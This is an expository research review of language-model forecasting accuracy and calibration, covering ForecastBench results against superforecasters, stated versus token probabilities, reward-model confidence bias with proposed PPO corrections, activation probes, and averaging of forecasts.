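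Every two weeks, software at the Forecasting Research Institute draws a new set of yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so no model can have memorised them. Half are market questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The software generates the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates from data series. One example is whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

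The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions, and 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could confer during the second half. Each group's score is based on its median forecast.

ForecastBench tested language models with several prompts. The simplest asked only for a probability, while a "scratchpad" prompt told the model to set out reasons on both sides first. Some versions added summaries of recent news, and others added the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline.

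The table gives some of the original Brier scores on the 200 questions that people also answered. The overall score is the average of the other two.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
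| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Market price on the due date, 50% on dataset questions | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model both with and without the market price. Adding news did not help it. The last row is a dummy entry that the researchers used to fill in missing forecasts, and it did better than any model on market questions. It had an advantage because the researchers scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the market's latest price, which favours anyone who stays close to the market.

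### The value of the market price

A model that is given the market price can score well by repeating it. In their October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that half of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

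The institute runs its own set of models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compared the two runs. After an adjustment for difficulty, the typical score on market questions was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085. Most of the accuracy on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt, and the models' forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price itself.

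A base model can presumably copy a number about as well as a chat model can. A model shown the price could therefore score nearly the same before and after tuning, even if tuning had badly damaged its ability to forecast. The damage would show only in runs without the price.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The forecasters compared in the 2024 scores answered the same questions. Models released later answer different questions, so the institute now corrects for difficulty. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.12 on questions where others typically score 0.10, and another scores 0.20 on questions where others typically score 0.22. The first forecaster has the better raw score, but the second did better relative to the difficulty of the questions.

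For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of the forecaster's usual error, the question's difficulty and chance. Because forecasters' question sets partly overlap, the institute can separate a forecaster's usual error from a question's difficulty.

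The institute then converts the result to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score with the average difficulty added back. On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. For example, the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, or an index of 75.6.

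In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The index fell because harder questions later raised the average difficulty, so index values from different dates are not comparable.

### The standing of the best systems in 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

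Nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI (p = 0.41 for the difference), followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). The superforecasters were still narrowly first overall that month, with an index of 69.3 according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the forecasting company Lightning Rod. On market questions alone, Cassi led them by 76.6 to 75.6 in August. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a similar near-tie between bots and professionals on Metaculus.

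"Parity" here depends on a long extrapolation, because the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024 and the newest systems have never faced those questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises this objection and adds that developers now know how the dataset questions are built, which the superforecasters did not. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, since it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also concedes that the comparison gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

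### Which models were entered

Karger and colleagues say they tested 17 "instruction-following chat models" without further fine-tuning. The main text names 16, and an appendix adds a "Llama-3-7B". Meta never released Llama 3 in that size, so the list is not a precise record of what they ran.

The leaderboard gives fuller names for some of the open models, such as Llama-3-70b-Chat-Hf, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-V0.1 and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, all of which are tuned. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to follow instructions, although it continues text as a base model does.

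Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are harder to classify because each name could refer to a base model or its chat version. The chat version is much more likely. The general description suggests this, and so does an appendix that reprints earlier scores from Halawi and colleagues. It lists 0.264 for "Llama-2-7B" and 0.268 for "Llama-2-13B", which are the chat models' scores, so the paper evidently drops "chat" from some names.

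The same appendix contains the closest thing to a comparison of tuning methods. On older questions that had already resolved, a version of Mixtral-8x7B labelled "Instruct" scored 0.238 and one labelled "DPO" scored 0.248. These scores don't show that DPO made forecasts less accurate, because Mistral also used DPO on its Instruct model. Both versions were tuned, but with different recipes. Each score also has a margin of error of 0.010, which is as large as the gap between them.

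Later rounds have a "Baseline" leaderboard, but it lists ordinary chat models without search tools or other additions, rather than base models. Outside teams can now enter any system on the main leaderboard, and some do so anonymously and without describing their methods, so one of those systems might include a base model. No entry identified as an untuned base model has a published score, and none of the bots in Metaculus's early tournaments is known to have used one.

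### What the upward trend can and cannot show

Tuned models have improved steadily on ForecastBench. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.016 Brier points a year. This trend does not show that tuning is harmless, because it would look the same if tuning reduced accuracy. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the base versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the table combines the tuned models' adjusted scores with three invented sets of scores for the base versions.

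| | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat versions, as published | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.030 |
| Base versions, if tuning costs 0.010 each time | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| Base versions, if the cost grows from 0.010 to 0.030 | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Base versions, if tuning helps by 0.010 each time | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.030 |

The published scores are consistent with every row in the table. At the current rate of progress, a constant loss of 0.010 would put tuned models about seven months behind where they could have been, but it would not be visible in the trend.

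Comparing models on ForecastBench cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because too much else differs between them. Newer models have usually been trained with more computing power and more recent data. OpenAI's o3, which led the language models on dataset questions in October 2025, also had extensive training in reasoning. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The Baseline leaderboard excludes search and combined forecasts, but the other differences remain. According to Dominus, the institute intends to retire that leaderboard.

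In the original paper, Karger and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena made better forecasts, with a correlation of −0.68 between rating and Brier score (lower scores are better). Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. This result seems to bear more directly on preference tuning, because the ratings measure roughly what tuning aims to improve. But the correlation between Brier score and the computing power used in training was almost the same, at −0.67. Bigger models please voters more and also forecast better, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of tuning either.

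The trend confirms what the Metaculus results suggested, that tuning does not prevent strong forecasting. If tuning limits a model's accuracy at all, the limit must be near or above the level of superforecasters, at least for yes-or-no questions and with the help of search and averaging. The benchmark has not included forecasts of quantities, so it cannot show whether the same is true for them, and the Llama-3.1 epidemic forecasts suggest that tuning could reduce accuracy most there. The institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026.

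### Why nobody has run the matched test

No one appears to have published a comparison of a base model with its own chat version on questions about real events, on ForecastBench or any other benchmark. The existing comparisons of such pairs use only exam questions and number series.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no news or prices. On the more recent half of the questions, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.210 with 32 billion parameters and 0.234 with 7 billion. Giving every question the overall frequency of "Yes" would have scored 0.216. Alibaba has also released base versions of both Qwen models, so the study could have compared them with the instruct versions on the same questions.

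Part of the reason must be that few people have wanted to. Most forecasting research aims to find the best system or to track progress, and a base model is poorly suited to either aim. There are also three practical obstacles.

The most immediate problem is the format. ForecastBench's scratchpad prompt is a list of seven instructions ending with a request for a number between two asterisks, and a base model may respond by writing more instructions. The benchmark's original rules would have hidden this failure because they replaced a missing market forecast with the market price and a missing dataset forecast with 50%. On the full set of 1,000 questions, a model that never answered would have scored 0.149 and ranked 17th, just ahead of GPT-4o with the scratchpad prompt and no market price (0.150). Dominus reports that missing forecasts now all count as 50% and that a model must answer 95%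 of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

Access is a harder problem. The leading developers keep their base versions private, so outsiders can only test open models, which are usually weaker. The smaller Qwen model, for example, did worse than a constant forecast. A test on such a model could detect added overconfidence but could hardly detect a loss of knowledge, because the model had so little to begin with.

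Knowledge cut-offs, the dates at which training data ends, are another complication. Karger and colleagues point out that post-training can add information from after the pretraining cut-off. A chat model might therefore forecast better than its base version only because its training data includes more recent news. Cut-offs are also easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues treat every market that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as safely beyond their models' training data, but their own table lists later cut-offs for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026. Some of the outcomes may have been in the training data.

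### An experiment that would fill the gap

A good test on open models is possible despite these obstacles. It mainly requires a family of models whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its Olmo models, with separate versions after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Comparing these versions would show at which stage any loss of accuracy appears, whereas comparing only a base and a chat model would not. Adding the base and chat versions of other models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, would show whether the result holds for other developers' methods.

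The questions should have resolved well after the latest training cut-off of any version. ForecastBench publishes its past questions and their outcomes, so researchers wouldn't need to wait for new events. They would leave out the market price and run every model once with the question alone and once with a fixed set of news summaries written before the forecast date. The news would reduce any advantage the chat version had from more recent training data, and it would give weaker models something to reason about.

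All versions would receive the same plain-text prompt, containing several older questions with a sensible forecast after each. A model given four low forecasts in a row may write a fifth, so the test would use a few different sets of examples, with high and low forecasts in varying order, to show how much the choice of examples affects the results. The tuned versions would then answer again in their own chat format, because people use them that way and because the format alone changed some results on exams and number series.

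The researchers would record each version's token probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and, separately, its stated probability. To get the stated probability, they could average the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, which avoids the randomness of sampling one answer. Having the models reason first would have to be a separate condition.

Because every version answers the same questions, the researchers would not need to adjust the scores for difficulty. They would subtract one version's squared error from another's on each question and average the differences. They would also split each Brier score into miscalibration and resolution to distinguish overconfidence, which can be repaired, from lost knowledge.

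The test would have to be much larger than the early tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), an earlier version of Lu's paper, cites an estimate that on a set of 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random error would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Giving both versions the same questions makes a difference between them much easier to detect. Assuming the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, about 1,800 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.010. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is realistic, since they detected a difference of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus with about 1,500 questions.

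The weak point in that calculation is its assumption that the forecasts are independent. Eight forecasts about the same temperature series are related, and so are twenty questions about one election. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests do not account for such links. A careful analysis would group related questions and treat each group as one unit, which might require several thousand questions. Running that many questions on open models with up to 70 billion parameters would still take only a modest amount of computing.

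## Probabilities that chat models state in words

Most forecasting tournaments score the number a chat model writes, so damage to its token probabilities matters less if that number is still reliable. Nearly all the research on these written probabilities uses questions with known answers, where the probability is the model's confidence that its answer is right. The section ends with the two studies that cover real future events.

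### One tuned model, two readings

*Just Ask for Calibration* makes the main case for stated probabilities. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Because many of these models do not reveal their token probabilities, the paper estimated the probability of an answer by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer.

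They compared this share with the probability a model stated when asked to give its best guess and say how likely that guess was to be right. In another version, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and they kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE for each method.

| Model | TriviaQA: sampled | TriviaQA: stated, one guess | TriviaQA: stated, four guesses | SciQ: sampled | SciQ: stated, one guess | SciQ: stated, four guesses |
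|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 chat (70B) | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On TriviaQA, the probability stated with a single guess was better calibrated than the samples for every model, and it cut GPT-4's ECE by more than two thirds. On SciQ, it barely helped the GPT models and made both Claude models worse. The large improvements on SciQ came from asking for four guesses, an idea based on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. TruthfulQA remained hard even with four guesses, with GPT-4's ECE at 0.198, down from 0.445 with sampling.

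A stated number can have a lower ECE without carrying more information. When the researchers fitted a temperature to each confidence measure before computing the Brier score, the samples did better than a single stated guess on TriviaQA for four of the five models, including Llama 2 chat (0.156 against 0.186). On the other two datasets, the stated number usually did better. The stated probability therefore seems to contain partly different information from the spread of sampled answers.

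The benefit also depended on when the researchers asked for the probability. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131, close to the 0.140 from sampling. On SciQ, it rose to 0.340, well above the 0.256 from sampling.

### Round numbers between 80% and 100%

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) report less favourable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They asked five models to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence in each answer. The subjects included arithmetic, counting, dates, sport, law and business ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3.

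Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people write about confidence. If so, part of the habit comes from the pretraining text and would exist without preference tuning. Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning, had an average ECE of 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.44 of the Llama 2 chat model, which had been through RLHF. Vicuna was much smaller, so the comparison is only weak support for the idea.

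The stated confidences were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidences would give 0.5. GPT-4 averaged 0.627, and the other four models averaged between 0.51 and 0.57.

A low ECE can be misleading. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and claimed 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

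Xiong and colleagues also measured how often five sampled answers from GPT-3.5 agreed with one another. This agreement was a better measure of confidence than the number the model stated, the reverse of the TriviaQA result. Across five datasets, agreement had an average ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.250 and 0.564 for the stated confidence. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.927 for agreement and 0.548 for stated confidence.

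The difference in tasks may explain this. A model that makes a calculation error will often make a different one next time, so its answers disagree, whereas a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time. The wording of the request also matters. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses at once, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, about as good as sampling, but the AUROC of 0.652 was still lower.

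### Base and tuned models asked for a percentage

Neither paper compares a tuned model's stated confidence with that of its base version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made this comparison on the same six pairs of open models whose token probabilities had become more overconfident after tuning. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time as the answer and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

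They recorded the confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave the token "true" when asked whether the answer was right. The table gives the expected calibration errors (ECEs). Its last row is from a further experiment in which the answer appeared in the user's message instead of the model's.

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 (70B), percentage | Six-model average, percentage | Six-model average, phrase | Six-model average, "true" token |
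|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Instruct, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Instruct, chat template, model's own answer | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Instruct, chat template, user's answer | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Asking for a percentage did not close the calibration gap between base and tuned models. The instruct version of the larger Llama model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 in the chat template, compared with 0.17 for its base version. Most of that increase appeared only with the template, but across the six models, tuning accounted for nearly three quarters of the average increase.

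All these percentages are poor, including those of the base models. Each question has one correct option out of four, so answering 25% for every option would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Only the larger Llama model beat this, in its base version and in its instruct version with a plain prompt. The four confidences for a question should sum to 100%, but for instruct models in the chat template the sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

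The percentages may also reflect how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues obtained them. To correct for a bias toward particular labels, they measured how much adding the question to the prompt raised each number's log-probability, and took the number with the largest increase. This may not be the number the model would write.

These findings are compatible with *Just Ask for Calibration* because the two papers make different comparisons. *Just Ask for Calibration* compared two ways of getting probabilities from the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used one method to compare base and tuned models. Suppose a tuned model has an ECE of 0.20 from its samples and 0.10 from its stated numbers, and its base version has an ECE of 0.05 by either method. Using the stated numbers would undo much of the calibration loss from tuning, but the base model would still be better calibrated.

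In the newer data, the larger Llama instruct model had an ECE of 0.11 from its token probabilities in the chat template and 0.41 from its stated percentages. These two ECEs are not comparable enough to show which way of measuring the model's confidence is better. The token probabilities must add up to 100% across the four options, but the stated percentages need not. The model also had to rate three wrong options as though it had chosen them, whereas in *Just Ask for Calibration* each model rated only its own guesses.

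### An answer from the model or from the user

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's question.

Average confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers when the models gave percentages, and 27 points higher when they chose phrases. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on a version of MMLU without answer options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap was 11 points for percentages. The gap would have been reversed if the models had mainly been flattering the user, a well-documented tendency known as sycophancy.

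This may help explain why GPT-3.5's calibration got worse when it gave its probability in a second message, since its own answer was already part of the conversation. Xiong and colleagues had tried a similar remedy in 2023, having a model answer in one chat and rate the answer in a separate one. Of the prompts they tested, this gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This lowered the average ECE for percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. For phrases, it lowered the ECE to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. The benefit varied widely between models. The ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.33 for the larger Qwen3 model, but only from 0.41 to 0.39 for the larger Llama model.

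Much of the improvement may be a general drop in confidence. With percentages, average confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE fell almost as much, by 0.179. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so lowering every number would have improved the scores. The same change could make a forecaster that is usually right underconfident. The effect does seem partly selective, since some wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The wording also changed with the position, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position may not be responsible for the whole effect.

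The finding applies most directly to forecasts in which a model first names an outcome, such as the winner of an election, and then rates its choice. It applies less directly to questions such as "Will the central bank cut rates by December?", where the model estimates the probability of an event without first giving an answer. If a system uses the same model to draft and check a forecast, presenting the draft as someone else's might still help.

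### What reward models prefer

Preference tuning could teach overstatement if the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this, using about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. In each pair, one answer is labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected).

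The researchers made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a confidence of 0 to 3, and scored both with a reward model. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the chosen answers, where high confidence could be reasonable because the answers are good, but also for 87% of the rejected answers.

When each chosen answer was given a low confidence score and each rejected answer a high one, ArmoRM preferred the rejected answer in 59% of pairs, up from 8% without any scores. A model tuned with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward, had a weaker bias. It preferred the high-confidence copy of an answer to the low-confidence copy about 60% of the time, for both chosen and rejected answers.

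The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, so tuning with them would push stated numbers toward greater confidence. Cautious early forecasts from GPT-4 had led some people to suspect the opposite, that raters preferred hedging. The study did not test forecasts, though, and a reward model that gives a higher score to an answer followed by "Confidence: 9" might not score "90%" above "70%" for an election.

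### How much RLHF raised stated confidence

Leng and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuned models with versions further tuned by RLHF or DPO, which isolates the effect of preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the preference-tuned models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used a wider range.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. They tested each model on six datasets with two prompts. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the ECE in nine of the 12 cases. For Mistral-7B, it raised the ECE in eight of the 12, each time by less than 0.02. The researchers summarise the result as worse calibration, but their figures are less clear.

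One reason expected calibration error (ECE) can fall after PPO is that PPO often improved accuracy when the models were already stating high confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, this sum was 98.5% for Llama3-8B before PPO and 99.6% after it. Stated confidence could hardly rise further, but accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so ECE fell.

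A variant of PPO gives stronger evidence that a biased reward raises stated confidence. Ordinary PPO training never asked the model for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could affect such scores only indirectly. The variant used the same reward model but requested a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On CommonsenseQA, when Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, the sum of accuracy and ECE was about 93% before PPO, 94% after ordinary PPO, and nearly 100% after the variant. RLHF can therefore teach a model to overstate its confidence, most clearly when training rewards stated confidence directly.

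### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs new human labels. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each chosen and each rejected answer appears once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The training loss is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls when the reward model favours high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

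The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r for what remains, and compares r with a running average m of recent rewards. The language model then receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.4. An answer with a reward of 1 earns 1.48 with a stated confidence of 90% but only 0.52 with 10%. An answer with a reward of −0.2 earns −0.68 with 90% and 0.28 with 10%.

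PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced overconfidence compared with ordinary PPO. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA questions without reasoning first, its expected calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy was about 76% after ordinary PPO and about 77% after either of the other two. Scores on a test of general conversation also stayed about the same.

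The corrections did less to help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In the same CommonsenseQA test, the AUROC was 0.58 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. On GSM8K without reasoning, where Llama3-8B got only about one problem in nine right, the ECE remained above 0.80 with both corrections.

In principle, PPO-C also encourages extreme confidence. For a given answer, its reward is linear in the stated confidence, so, as with the absolute error, the best response is always an extreme, here 0% or 100%. A reward based on the Brier score avoids this. PPO-C also treats an above-average score from the reward model as a sign that the answer is good, but a forecast's score may be only weakly related to what happens.

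### Forecasts averaged over possible numbers

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average all the numbers that GPT-4o might write as its forecast, weighting each by its token probability. If the weights were 60% on "70", 30% on "80" and 10% on "20", the forecast would be 68%. They use the spread of these numbers to measure uncertainty.

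To test the system, the researchers had a language model invent 150 possible events on 15 topics in February 2024, using recent trends in the news. An automatic fact-checker decided in October which had happened, and a manual check found no mistakes. After discarding events that had already happened by February, they used half the remainder to fit a recalibration curve and the other 72 as the test set. The system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o.

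This comparison doesn't show that the token probabilities helped. The full system also searched for news, extracted the main events from the headlines and recalibrated its forecasts, and plain GPT-4o apparently did none of these. To measure the value of averaging over numbers, Soru and Marshall would have had to run the same system with only GPT-4o's most probable number.

The sample of 72 events is also small, and the system's own forecast generator wrote the questions. Soru and Marshall compare the system's score with 0.25 for random guessing, which is easy to beat. If a quarter of the events happened, forecasting 25% every time would score 0.1875, almost the same as the system.

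OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the system must have produced its probabilities more than two months after the questions were written. Soru and Marshall do not say whether the news search excluded articles from those months, which raises a further doubt. The result shows that the method is workable but provides little evidence that it recovers accuracy lost in tuning.

### Probabilities read from inside the model

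In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) read the model's activations instead of using its token probabilities or stated numbers. Activations are the numbers that a model's internal layers compute as it processes text. The researchers mainly used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B further for forecasting, with rewards that a program could check.

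The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset of forecasting questions with short free-form answers, such as where a rapper charged with a terrorism offence would have his first court hearing. The model received any news summaries the search had found, reasoned, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. The model was told in the prompt that a Brier score would determine its reward. Yet on one version of the test set, it stated a probability of about 50% on average and was right about 37% of the time.

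The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. They trained it on questions with known outcomes, without changing the model, and tested it on 302 other questions with ten answers each. The table includes the same comparison for two general chat models from Zhipu AI, with 2,960 test answers for each.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
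|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | about 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For the Eternis model, the probe halved the ECE. When the model gave a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the observed frequencies throughout. The probe also kept its advantage on questions from two news sources outside the training data, although its ECE rose to 0.140 on one of them.

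Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is mainly a failure to report what the model represents internally. But the probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, while the stated probabilities were not adjusted to match any. On the Eternis model, the probe and the stated probabilities had almost the same AUROC, so the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using past outcomes to adjust the stated probabilities, for example by treating "93%" as 70%, might have produced much of the same gain.

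The researchers' comparison was fairer on competition mathematics, because there they did recalibrate the stated numbers of a model trained to give calibrated confidence. After recalibration, those numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

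The forecasting result for GLM-4.5-Air is harder to attribute to recalibration, because rescaling alone would not change the AUROC. The probe still had an AUROC advantage of 0.110 after the researchers removed cases in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. The model's activations therefore contained information about the forecast that its stated probability did not reflect. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage shrank to 0.055 after a similar check and was no longer statistically significant.

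Something other than preference tuning may cause the gap between the stated numbers and the activations. All three models had been through post-training, and Sarfati and colleagues tested no base versions on forecasts. The last stage of the Eternis model's training also used checkable rewards instead of raters' preferences. Probing a base model and its chat version would show whether tuning removes information about uncertainty or only changes the number the model writes.

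Reasoning before answering did little to change the confidence that models stated. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger, 32-billion-parameter Eternis model answer each question ten times immediately and ten times after its usual reasoning. The average stated confidence for each question was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and on 67% of questions the immediate answer matched the one the model most often reached after reasoning.

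## Averaging and rescaling chat-model forecasts

Users who cannot retrain a chat model can still adjust its forecasts. They can average several forecasts of the same event to reduce errors that vary from one forecast to the next. They can also rescale forecasts with a curve fitted to past outcomes to correct errors that follow a regular pattern. If preference tuning mostly adds these two kinds of error, the damage is easy to repair.

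### Which errors cancel

Suppose that n forecasts of an event each miss its true probability by some error. The errors have an average of b and a variance of σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average of the n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The errors add this amount to the part of the Brier score that comes from chance. Only the last term depends on n. Averaging ten forecasts removes 90% of that term, and averaging a hundred removes 99%. The table shows the total when b is zero and σ is 20 percentage points.

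| Correlation between errors | One forecast | Ten forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Repeated samples from one model reflect the same training data and tendencies, so their errors are probably highly correlated. If tuning has led the model to forecast 70% when 85% is right, every sample is 0.15 too low, which adds 0.0225 to the Brier score no matter how many samples the user averages. Combining forecasts from different developers' models should lower the correlation, but it will not remove a bias that tuning has caused in all of them.

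Averaging is still at least as good as picking one of the forecasts at random. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a forecaster who says 0% half the time and 100% the other half. This forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.5, while the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, tested whether a crowd of models could forecast as well as a crowd of people. They used 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B, and 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. They put each question to each model three times and took the median of all the replies. They compared this with the median human forecast from the tournament, which had 925 participants.

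The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). The models also did significantly better than always forecasting 50%.

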